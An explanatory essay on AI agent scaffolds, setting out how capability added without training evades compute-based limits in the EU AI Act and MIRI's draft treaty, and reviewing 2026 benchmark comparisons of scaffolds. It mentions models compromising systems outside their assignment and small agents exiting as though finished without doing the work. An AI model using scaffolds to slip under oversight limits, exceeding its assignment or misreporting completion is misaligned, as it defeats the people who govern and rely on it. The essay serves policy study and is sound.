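# Agent scaffolds and tools: AI capability gained without training

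## What scaffolds are and what training limits count

An agent scaffold is software that surrounds a trained AI model, passes it information and acts on its outputs. A language model on its own turns text into more text. Inside a scaffold, the same model can search the web, run programs, keep notes from one day to the next, attempt a problem fifty times and hand parts of a job to other copies of itself. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds for writing software.

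Scaffolds matter to AI policy because most proposals to halt or slow the development of the most capable systems limit the computation used for training, and building a scaffold uses none. These proposals usually leave existing models in use, so someone could make one more capable with a scaffold without doing anything the rules cover.

### Training a model and running it

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers (often hundreds of billions of them), and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds text forward through the model in small pieces called tokens, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and then works backward through the network, adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The developer stops after trillions of tokens, and the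 weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model again. Fine-tuning and post-training both mean further training of a finished model, usually on much less data.

Running a model, or inference, uses only the forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged. The model takes in text and produces a token, which the computer appends to the text before running the model again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the bare model as a "stateless text-completion engine". Its output depends on its weights and the text it receives in the current run, not on earlier runs.

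### The agent loop

A scaffold works around this by running the model repeatedly, each time with a record of what has happened so far. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to find out why the checkout page rejects valid postcodes.

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, the owner's request, a list of the available tools with the format for calling each one, and any notes from earlier sessions.
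2. The model runs on that prompt and outputs some text. Part of it is reasoning about the problem, and part is a request in the agreed format to search the shop's code for the word "postcode".
3. The scaffold recognises the request, checks it against its permission rules and runs the search. The model has only produced text; ordinary software does the searching.
4. The search returns a result, say the names of three files and the matching lines.
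5. The scaffold adds the request and the result to its record of the run, and may save a short note to a file for later. If the record has outgrown the amount of text the model can take in, the scaffold shortens it.
6. The updated record becomes the next prompt, and the cycle starts again.

The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or number of rounds. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) credits an earlier method, ReAct, with formalising this cycle of reasoning, action and observation. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that an ordinary question and answer is the smallest case of the cycle, with one run of the model and no outside action.

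Every round of the loop is inference, which leaves the model itself unchanged. An agent that tries a repair, gets a failed test back and then tries a different repair has learned something in a loose sense, but the lesson is in the text that the scaffold feeds back, and it is lost if that text is deleted.

The vocabulary is still unsettled, and many engineers say "harness" where others say "scaffold". *Harness Engineering* (2026) dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026 and traces the popularity of the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" to a series of articles from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents. Some authors use "scaffold" for the parts that exist before a run starts and "harness" for the software that executes the run. Gertler and colleagues drop that distinction because the running software keeps rebuilding the parts that were supposed to exist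 beforehand. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, calls scaffolding a "fuzzy term" for code around a model that augments what it can do, typically excluding anything that alters the model's internals. In this wide sense, "scaffold" covers the whole layer around the model but not the model's weights.

### Four things a scaffold can add

Tools are the simplest addition. A language model may well get the product of two twelve-digit numbers wrong if it has to produce the digits directly. With a tool that runs code, it can write a one-line program that computes the product exactly.

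Memory lets an agent continue its work across sessions. A research agent that spends a week on one question can save its list of sources and findings to a file each evening, and the scaffold can include that file in the first prompt the next morning.

A scaffold can also make a model more reliable through repetition. For example, it can run the model twenty times on the same programming problem, test all twenty programs and keep one that passes. This requires an answer checker, which is a test, a program or another model that checks whether an answer is right. A bad checker will pass wrong answers.

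Orchestration divides a task among several instances of a model. For a survey of the research on a drug, one instance might split the job into ten questions, ten others might each research one, and a final one might merge their reports. All the instances can have the same weights and differ only in their prompts.

Gertler and colleagues divide the layer more finely, into eight components, some of which restrict what an agent can do rather than extend it. A sandbox limits the files and networks that an agent's actions can reach. A permission model sets which actions need a person's approval. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments in which OpenAI found that its models' propensity to compromise computer systems outside their assignment could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the scaffold and instructions of its released products instead of a research set-up.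 The figure is the developer's own and comes from one evaluation, so it should not be read as a general measure of how much scaffolds improve safety.

None of these additions requires retraining, and they can change scores substantially. Gertler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of a set of mobile-programming tasks in one scaffold and 12% in another, though the comparison did not hold computation equal. They also concede that the boundary between model and scaffold is not always sharp. Developers post-train models to work with particular scaffolds, which changes the models' weights.

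### How regulators count training

An input-based prohibition forbids AI development by what goes into it, such as chips or training computation. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate a total. The first works from the model's design. For many large language models,

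C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training computation in FLOP, P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The six is roughly two operations per weight and token for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. The Commission works the sum for a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and gets about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The second way works from the hardware: multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, by the peak speed of each chip and by the share of that speed the developer actually achieved. An estimate may be off by up to 30%.

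Deciding what counts toward the total takes more judgement. *Recital 111*, part of the preamble to the EU's AI Act, includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The European Commission's guidelines apply this quite strictly in places. For example, a developer who generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation behind all 100. The total excludes evaluations, safety tests and the computation that originally trained a parent model whose outputs the developer copies. Scaffolds appear on neither list. However, the guidelines tell providers, as a general rule, to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, and a determined regulator might try to apply that rule to some scaffold work before release. Applying it to the everyday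 running of a finished model would be much harder, because the recital says "prior to deployment".

### Where the lines are

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and so poses "systemic risk". The law does not forbid training such a model, but it requires the provider to evaluate it, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The threshold was unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, and the Commission's powers to enforce the duties took effect on 2 August, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company that modifies somebody else's model legally becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General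 FAQ*. A company that only builds a scaffold around the model uses no training computation, so it stays below that threshold.

The United States had a reporting requirement at 10^26 FLOP under Executive Order 14110. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists that order as revoked.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks), has proposed much lower limits, including a ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty under which training runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal. They estimate that sixteen H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost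 about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach the lower limit. The upper limit is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. They acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

Scher and colleagues add a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on the further training of models that predate the treaty. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop people from using them and aim only to prevent large modifications. The strongest model permitted under such a treaty would therefore probably be an old one, trained with more computation than the treaty would allow for a new one.

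The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. A scaffold does not change the parameters, so building one is not a training run at any scale. The draft also restricts research, but its definition of frontier methods excludes techniques such as prompting that do not change a trained model.

### What the count misses

By the formula above, training a model with 100 billion weights on 1.6 trillion tokens of text takes 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's prohibition. Its owner could then give it a shell (a program for typing commands to a computer) and a memory store, and run a hundred copies of it day and night under an orchestrating program, without changing the training count.

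Running the model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a hundred copies that each write 50 tokens a second for a year would use roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP, ignoring the computation needed to read their prompts. That is about a thirtieth of the computation used in the original training and three times the level at which Scher and colleagues would put a training run under monitoring, but it doesn't count as training because it updates no weights. Their draft does require every cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents to sit in a declared and monitored facility. A hundred copies at this pace need about 10^15 FLOP per second, close to the peak speed of a single H100. Real systems need several chips, both to hold the weights and because chips rarely reach their peak speed, but my rough guess is that the cluster would still be under the sixteen-chip limit.

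### Limits on inputs and limits on ability

A capability red line instead forbids a level of ability, such as the ability to automate AI research, however the developer reached it. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but they limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training. Anyone with the plans for a training run can estimate its FLOP in advance.

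Testing a model after training has its own difficulty, because the result depends on the scaffold as well as the model, as Gertler and colleagues argue about benchmark scores. A laboratory that tests a model in a basic scaffold and finds it below a red line learns little about how the same weights would perform in a better one, which may not exist until a year after the test. AISafety.info therefore recommends that evaluators put dedicated effort into scaffolding, since users will do so.

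The EU's law combines both approaches. Training computation only creates a presumption, and under Article 51 a model can also qualify through a capability evaluation or a Commission decision. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* adds that the Act recognises autonomy and access to tools as influences on systemic risk. Ansari is right that the EU threshold does not cover inference, but the rest of the law leaves the Commission some room to take scaffolds into account.

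Whether training limits need to account for scaffolds depends first on how much a scaffold can add to a fixed model. Ansari suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in one that compensates with repeated sampling and longer reasoning. He presents this hundredfold reduction as a possibility and gives no measurement of it. If the true figure is small, a training limit can ignore scaffolds. If it is large, a government that wants to restrict scaffolds too has to define which work on them it would forbid or license, even though the same loop that repairs a shop's checkout page might also run an automated laboratory. It also has to find a way to verify compliance, even though a programmer can write a scaffold on a laptop and the software leaves no trace in the model's weights.

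## Four views on whether training limits are enough

Writers on AI governance largely agree that running a model for longer can partly make up for training it with less computation, but they disagree about what governments should do about this. MIRI wants to stop training early enough that the problem hardly arises. Others would limit how models run, regulate what finished systems do, or leave the software alone and build defences. Most of these writers discuss inference compute in general, and scaffolds only as one way of using it. This distinction sometimes matters, because a tool such as a calculator can add an ability for almost no computation.

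### Stopping before a dangerous model exists

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models. That works only if none of these models is dangerous to run, and Scher and colleagues want governments to act while that is still true. Once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments have to control inference as well as training, and Scher and colleagues expect those controls to be more invasive.

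Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a later MIRI paper, that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. A government that wanted to stop people from using the model would have to find and watch very small clusters. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte and a state could probably never prove to a rival that it had destroyed every copy.

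Nobody knows how much training it takes to produce such a model. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares this to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but can't see it, so the sensible thing is to brake now.

Scaffolds make it harder to defend the claim that existing models are safe to run. Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a model that would, or if someone could modify it to do either. On a broad reading, putting a model in a better scaffold is a modification. A model that is harmless in a chat window but dangerous in the best scaffold of 2028 would then already meet the definition. The argument for leaving inference unrestricted therefore depends on existing models being safe in scaffolds that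 nobody has built yet, which is a much stronger claim than that they are safe today.

MIRI also wants to ban some research, because the computation needed to train a model to a given ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls threefold each year, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At those rates, a hundredfold reduction would take between a little over one year and a little over four. Without a research ban, a fixed limit would soon allow models as capable as the ones it originally forbade. Scher and colleagues also worry that sudden jumps could come with little warning, for example from an innovation that makes much better use of inference.

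A better scaffold could be that kind of innovation, but the ban as drafted would probably not cover it. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty lists the restricted subjects as distributed training, better AI chips, chip manufacture, and "methods for training general-purpose AI systems" that would greatly raise capability or cut the computation needed. The treaty's technical body could revise most definitions unless the United States or China vetoed the change, and its head could change the FLOP limits for up to thirty days in an emergency. But lower training limits would not affect models that people already have.

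Another proposal would restrict the models that scaffold builders start from. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests, as a first line of defence, preventing the development of models that can automate the restricted research. An agreement might limit code to 5% of the training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. Presumably, neither rule would apply to a model trained before the agreement.

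Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge the concern that their proposed treaty relies on capability continuing to require large training runs. They see early signs of change in OpenAI's o-series models, which improve by reasoning for longer before they answer, but they think the treaty would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon. Barnett, also at MIRI, accepts that governments may have to monitor inference if enough of it can make a model dangerous. He adds that this much inference might require large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. That is plausible for a system that makes millions of attempts at a problem, but less so for one that gets the same improvement from better tools.

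Scher also calls verification of the research ban a weak point. He estimates that the top AI companies have 1,000 or 2,000 technical staff, and that the total is perhaps 100,000 people if hardware companies and others are included. Inspectors could interview and track that many people. But if AI systems come to do most of the research, inspectors will instead have to find out what people are running models for, which is the kind of control MIRI hoped to avoid by acting early.

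### Limiting how models run

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes controlling inference from the start. He wants the United States, China and other countries to agree on two caps. One limits the total computation behind any AI output to 10^27 FLOP, and the other limits a system's speed to 10^20 FLOP per second. He wants to prevent systems from becoming too powerful and from working too fast for people to control.

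His counting rule covers scaffolds. For each output, a company would add up every computation that could have changed it, including the training and running of every model involved and the work of any other software. If an orchestrating program sends a question to ten copies of a model and merges their replies, the computation done by all ten copies and the program counts, so a company could not avoid the cap by splitting a job among several small models.

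The caps are high, however. Aguirre roughly equates 10^20 FLOP per second with the output of about 100,000 H100 chips. A hundred copies of a model trained just under MIRI's limit might need only about 10^15 FLOP per second. Aguirre intends the caps as a backstop against superintelligence and relies on liability and licensing for systems below them. Companies would be strictly liable (responsible for harm without proof of fault) for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A company could avoid strict liability by showing that its system is passive and would stay passive "even under modest modification". A model that becomes an agent when someone adds a simple scaffold would presumably fail that test.

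Aguirre would like developers to build scaffolds that combine several AI components with ordinary software, so that people can follow what the parts are doing. He thinks limits on computation would make this design more practical than one huge opaque network. He concedes that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms could force governments to lower the caps or could make them irrelevant, and faster chips would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules. He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance, but argues that verification would need the cooperation of only a few large companies.

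Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, sees the same gap in training limits but is less hopeful about closing it. In his example, which is based on a rule of thumb rather than a measurement of a particular model, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 after its user increases inference ten-thousandfold. The user could save the extra inference for a few important tasks and run the model cheaply on everything else.

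Ord's main doubt is about what kind of rule could cover capability gained from extra inference. Training thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how somebody used the model. The same weights could go from legal to illegal because their owner ran them for longer. He tentatively suggests one threshold of 10^26 FLOP for all models and a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them make good use of extra inference. This would still regulate the model rather than its use, but Ord thinks it would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Developers now give most leading models this kind of post-training, so the lower threshold would probably apply to most of them.

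He also gives reasons why the gap may be smaller than his example suggests. With many methods for using extra inference, more computation eventually adds little until researchers find a better method, though he notes that laboratories were finding them quickly. Inference also costs money each time the model runs. If a model needs a hundred times as much computation per task, the same chips can complete only a hundredth as many tasks.

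Ord's objection is stronger against a limit on the computation used for each task than against Aguirre's cap on computing speed. A meter can measure a cluster's speed without anyone knowing what the cluster is working on, but somebody has to decide which earlier work counts toward an answer to total the computation behind it. A tool that adds an ability with almost no extra computation would not show up under either limit.

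### Regulating what the deployed system does

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, a position paper from IBM Research, gives four reasons why a limit on inference compute would fall short:

- Researchers know much less about how capability grows with inference than about how it grows with training.
- Several people can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other, and the chance that one copy finds a dangerous shortcut rises with the number of copies.
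- One run can store results that another run uses later, so it is unclear where a run begins and ends.
- Some agents may keep learning from their own work, which blurs the line between running a model and training it.

Osogami would regulate agents by how many actions they can take in a row before a person has to step in. A developer would tell the regulator which actions the agent can take, what limit it proposes, and what evidence there is that shorter sequences are safe. If experience shows that all sequences of 99 actions carry very low risk, the regulator can allow 100. The limit can leave out internal reasoning and count only actions that affect the outside world. For an agent that repairs a shop's website, it might count every change to the live site but not searches of the code. When several agents work together, the limit applies to their combined actions.

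This proposal applies to scaffolds more directly than a training limit does, because the scaffold carries out the actions and can stop when the allowance runs out, however much computation went into the model. But it is hard to decide what counts as one action. An agent that can run code can write a program that performs a thousand operations and start it with a single call. Osogami writes that an agent is not fit for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to check that each is safe. A strict reading would exclude most coding agents now on sale, since they can run almost any command.

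Osogami presents the idea as a starting point. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, and he accepts that malicious people would find ways around the rules, though courts could punish them afterwards. He would keep training computation as one part of a wider system of regulation, and he says there is currently no better way to evaluate a system for risks of human extinction.

In 2024, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued more broadly against relying on training thresholds. Osogami says she argued that thresholds should change as data and methods improve, and that regulators should also test systems for specific risks. According to Ansari, she considers the relationship between training computation and risk unstable, and thinks more computation does not always mean more risk, partly because capability depends on how people use a model after training.

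Ansari calls training thresholds necessary but not sufficient, and would use them to pick out models that deserve a closer look. He rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and judged that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use at a major provider. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two. The availability of this technology helps a government that wants to regulate cooperative companies at home. However, Ansari rated none of the twenty methods adequate against a highly capable state running models for itself, and he notes that fine-tuning can remove the controls inside a model. Many of the methods also depend on a commercial provider, so they are less effective when people run released weights on their own machines.

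He agrees with MIRI that monitoring inference is more intrusive than monitoring training runs, because checking individual queries affects users' privacy. Regulating deployed systems therefore looks more promising as domestic law than as a treaty between rivals, since each would suspect the other of running unmonitored agents.

### Leaving the software alone

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, think governments should mostly not restrict access to AI capabilities. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, recommends that the main approach to catastrophic risks be resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Their 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, applies the argument to restrictions on AI companies.

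Kapoor and Narayanan begin their argument against restriction by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Non-proliferation was costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are well known and models with released weights are at most months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep capabilities scarce would have to restrict released weights, then access to hosted models, and eventually what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who want such interventions to say in advance where they would stop. They also point to the 1990s, when the American government tried to control encryption software and later gave up most of the restrictions.

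This argument is about models, but it applies at least as well to scaffolds. Far more people can write a scaffold than can train a frontier model, so a ban would mostly affect people doing ordinary work.

Kapoor and Narayanan think that open tools can help defenders more than attackers. Their example is fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find the ones that break it. Fuzzers and similar tools have for years been far better than unaided people at finding software vulnerabilities, and anyone can download them. Defenders have deeper access to their own systems, so they can make better use of these tools. In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would put controls on later steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They don't oppose all hardware controls, and they describe export controls on chips as a modest intervention about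 which reasonable people can disagree.

They concede that early internet worms gave attackers a clear advantage for a while, and that teenagers brought down major websites. They do not expect the change to AI to be smooth, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids as badly defended. They also concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that the American government has been poor at the patient policymaking that resilience requires.

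Their point about the gap of a few months is strong against a country restricting only its own companies, but weaker against MIRI's plan. Open models catch up quickly because other developers keep training them, and a worldwide training limit would stop those developers too. Scaffolds would then be one of the main ways left to catch up, and the argument that software spreads easily would fully apply to them.

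Scher and colleagues answer the case for defences by arguing that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour the attacker so heavily that no affordable defence exists. They add that even where defenders might eventually win, as in computer security, AI systems may for a time be able to attack infrastructure that nobody has yet secured. The example of fuzzers does not settle whether defences are enough, because a company can patch its software in days but nobody can fix human immune systems that quickly.

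The two sides also expect very different rates of progress. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan by AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project, says the main disagreement is whether AI will start to improve itself. The forecasters expect this to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that make present estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. If they are right, hospitals and power companies may not have time to adapt.

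### Where the four views part

MIRI's plan depends most on how much a scaffold can add to an existing model. If a good enough scaffold could let a 2025 model automate AI research, a training ban would already be too late, even if every country obeyed it.

Whether a limit works also depends on where the gains come from. Running many attempts or copies takes a lot of chips, which Aguirre's caps could limit and Barnett's inspectors could see. Gains from better tools, memory or division of labour may need very little extra computation, so a rule based on FLOP would mostly miss them. A limit on autonomous action would have a better chance of catching them, if regulators could define an action so that an agent couldn't avoid the limit by combining many steps into one long program.

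The practical disagreements are about definition and enforcement. Ord doubts that a rule about use can have a clear boundary, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the controls would stop expanding once introduced. Ansari's ratings suggest that enforcement depends heavily on who has to comply. A company that sells hosted access can keep records and cut off customers, but a state with its own chips and a copy of the weights has no provider that can monitor it or cut it off.

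Finally, the views differ on how much time there is to build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan can accept some early damage because they expect defenders to catch up, but MIRI cannot because it thinks the first serious failure could be permanent. Evidence that AI systems can improve their own scaffolds, with each improvement making the next easier, would count heavily against waiting for defences. If such improvements kept levelling off, the case for restricting scaffolds would be much weaker.

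## How much a scaffold adds to a fixed model

In 2026 several research teams ran the same models in different scaffolds and reached very different conclusions about how much the scaffold matters. In one comparison, changing the scaffold raised a model's score by 28 percentage points. In another, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in results. Much of the disagreement comes from the teams' different choices of tasks, models and starting points. The comparisons below all cover a single agent with fixed weights, not teams of agents.

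### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a coding test are not the same amount of progress, and neither figure can be set against a limit on training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

CEG = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the model. C′ is the computation needed to train a model of the same family that matches the original model's scaffolded score without using the scaffold. Both figures assume efficient training, since a wasteful run would distort the ratio.

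Suppose a model trained with 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the level at which MIRI would prohibit training, solves 40% of a set of tasks on its own and 55% in a scaffold. If larger models of the same family first reach 55% without the scaffold at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the training compute, the gain is 5. On those tasks, the scaffolded model matches a model trained with nearly five times the compute limit. At the threefold yearly improvement in training efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, a gain of 5 equals about a year and a half of progress.

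Davidson and colleagues used published results for fourteen techniques rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a model with the technique beat a larger model without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain. Most of their estimates were above 5 and some were above 20. Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the work, gives a headline range of 5 to 20 times, at less than 1% of the cost of training, in its summary of the same title.

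Many of these techniques involved further training, so they changed the weights. Toolformer, for example, is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computation to train, on tests of facts and arithmetic, but it got no significant benefit from its translation tool. Davidson and colleagues could calculate a gain for only one of the techniques they classed as scaffolding, LATS, an agent that writes code, tests it and searches through alternative attempts. GPT-3.5 in LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Davidson's team estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much training computation as GPT-3.5, so the gain was above 10, but LATS used about 80 times as much inference. For the same agent on a question-answering test, they calculated a gain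 of about 400 from a line through two data points, and they call that figure very uncertain.

These numbers are useful as history but can't be applied to present models. Developers now train models to reason in steps and call tools, so the models already have some of the ability that add-ons supplied in 2023. Davidson and colleagues found a hint of this when they checked newer models, where step-by-step prompting gave smaller gains. They also did not know how the gain changes as training computation grows, or how much several techniques add together.

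The CEG is undefined for many of the tasks that people now give to agents. For example, a language model without tools can't operate a chemistry robot, however much computation went into its training, so C′ doesn't exist. Researchers in 2026 have therefore mostly compared one scaffold with another and reported the difference in percentage points. Converting those points into a CEG would require a series of models with known training computation, and companies often don't publish that figure for their leading models.

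### Comparisons that found large gaps

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a plain agent loop. The second had the model write a plan and then carry it out. In the third, the same model took turns as a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress. Starace planned three attempts at each of 139 questions for every combination of model and scaffold. On the harder questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in the plain loop and 84% in the third scaffold.

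That figure excludes runs that crashed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. There is a good case for excluding them, because the fault had nothing to do with the model's ability. But it occurred when agents fetched web pages, so the lost runs may not have been typical.

The difference in tools is a bigger complication. The plain loop had a browser that the agent had to operate page by page, while both planning scaffolds had the same web search tool and text editor. In Starace's statistical model, the two planning scaffolds helped Opus by almost the same amount, so much of the 28-point gain may come from better search rather than planning. The whole gain still comes from the scaffold, but a regulator who wanted to license the part responsible for it would need to know which part that was. Starace also switched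 off the models' reasoning mode to save money. With it on, the models might have done some of the planning on their own.

The better scaffolds used less computation. On the harder questions, the five models averaged 22 tool calls and 4,800 output tokens per attempt in the plain loop, compared with about 6 calls and 2,900 tokens when they planned first. Some searches ran on the providers' servers and may be missing from these counts. Even so, the gain did not come from the models writing more.

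An even larger gap appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation gave two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% on its Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is neutral between AI companies, and ARC Prize uses its score to compare models. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. These determine what the model still sees once the record of a long run has grown too large. An agent that loses its notes on how a puzzle works presumably has to work out the rules again. We can't infer from the two scores how much the same features would add to another model, because OpenAI may have trained Astra to work with them.

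On public leaderboards, the same model's score also varies widely between scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects results for Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands to a computer. For the twenty models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 13.6 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 59.4% to 80.2%. Different teams submitted these entries with different prompts and budgets, so Guo and colleagues treat them as observations rather than a controlled experiment. This gap also tends to grow as more teams submit entries for a model, even if scaffolds are not improving.

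With very small models, the scaffold can determine whether any work gets done. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights, small enough for one consumer graphics card, in five scaffolds. Each of the 18 tasks required the agent to leave certain files behind. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best scaffold scored 0.56 to 0.82 higher than the worst, depending on the model. Of 357 usable runs, 127 left none of the required files, and in 85 of these the program exited normally, as though it had finished. One rule that stops the agent from repeating itself added 0.41 to the smallest model's score.

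Wang and Huang wrote the winning scaffold, Mingbird, and designed it for small models, so their ranking needs independent confirmation. In their main round, the smallest model scored 0.664 in Mingbird, while a model six times its size scored 0.632 in OpenCode, a widely available coding scaffold. If both models had trained on the same amount of text, that would be a CEG of more than 6 relative to OpenCode. But when Wang and Huang reran the smallest model in Mingbird, it scored 0.503 in one round and 0.431 in another, both below the larger model's score, so the reruns don't show that gain.

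### Comparisons that found almost none

A very simple scaffold sometimes performs almost as well as a complex one. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, which an agent solves by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. Guo and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of them in mini-SWE-agent, which is roughly 100 lines of Python, and 77.6% in OpenHands, a full framework with file editing and web browsing. The comparison is not quite even, because the mini-SWE-agent score comes from a run with extended reasoning; at a medium setting it was 74.4%. Anthropic reported 80.9% with its own unpublished scaffold, 4.1 points above the higher mini-SWE-agent score.

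*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found still smaller differences under better controls. It tested three models with released weights (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Across the scaffolds, GLM-5.3 solved 95.6% to 96.6% of the tasks and Kimi K3 solved 96.0% to 97.7%. Only Inkling, the weakest of the three, varied much, from 84.1% to 91.6%. Across all runs, the task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

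The scaffold did affect token use for one model, Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) also found that the model mattered far more than the scaffold in scientific work. The study covered more than 25,000 runs in eight fields, including molecular simulation and the identification of unknown compounds. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance explained by the statistical analysis, and the scaffold accounted for 1.5%.

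Ríos-García and colleagues also put the opening steps of an earlier successful run into the agent's record before it started. In routine computational work, one or two of these steps raised the success rate. When an agent had to form and test hypotheses, it improved only if it received nearly the whole solution. They conclude that scaffold engineering alone can't repair the agents' reasoning. They tested only two scaffolds, which is too few to support so broad a claim, but their results do suggest that hints and structure add little when a model lacks the reasoning a task requires.

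### Why the results conflict

A share of variance depends heavily on what the researchers chose to vary. Ríos-García and colleagues compared models as far apart as GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), but their two scaffolds were both simple loops with standardised tools. When the models vary widely and the scaffolds vary little, the model will nearly always account for most of the variance. The 0.3% that Dan and colleagues report has a similar problem. In the same analysis the model explained only 2.7%, even though the choice of model clearly matters.

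The choice of baseline scaffold matters just as much, because it can determine whether the gain appears to shrink or grow as models improve. In Wang and Huang's results, Mingbird's lead over Pi fell from 0.48 with the smallest model to 0.08 with the largest, while its lead over mini-SWE-agent grew from 0.65 to 0.82. The small models scored close to zero with mini-SWE-agent at most sizes because they could not reliably produce replies in the format it requires.

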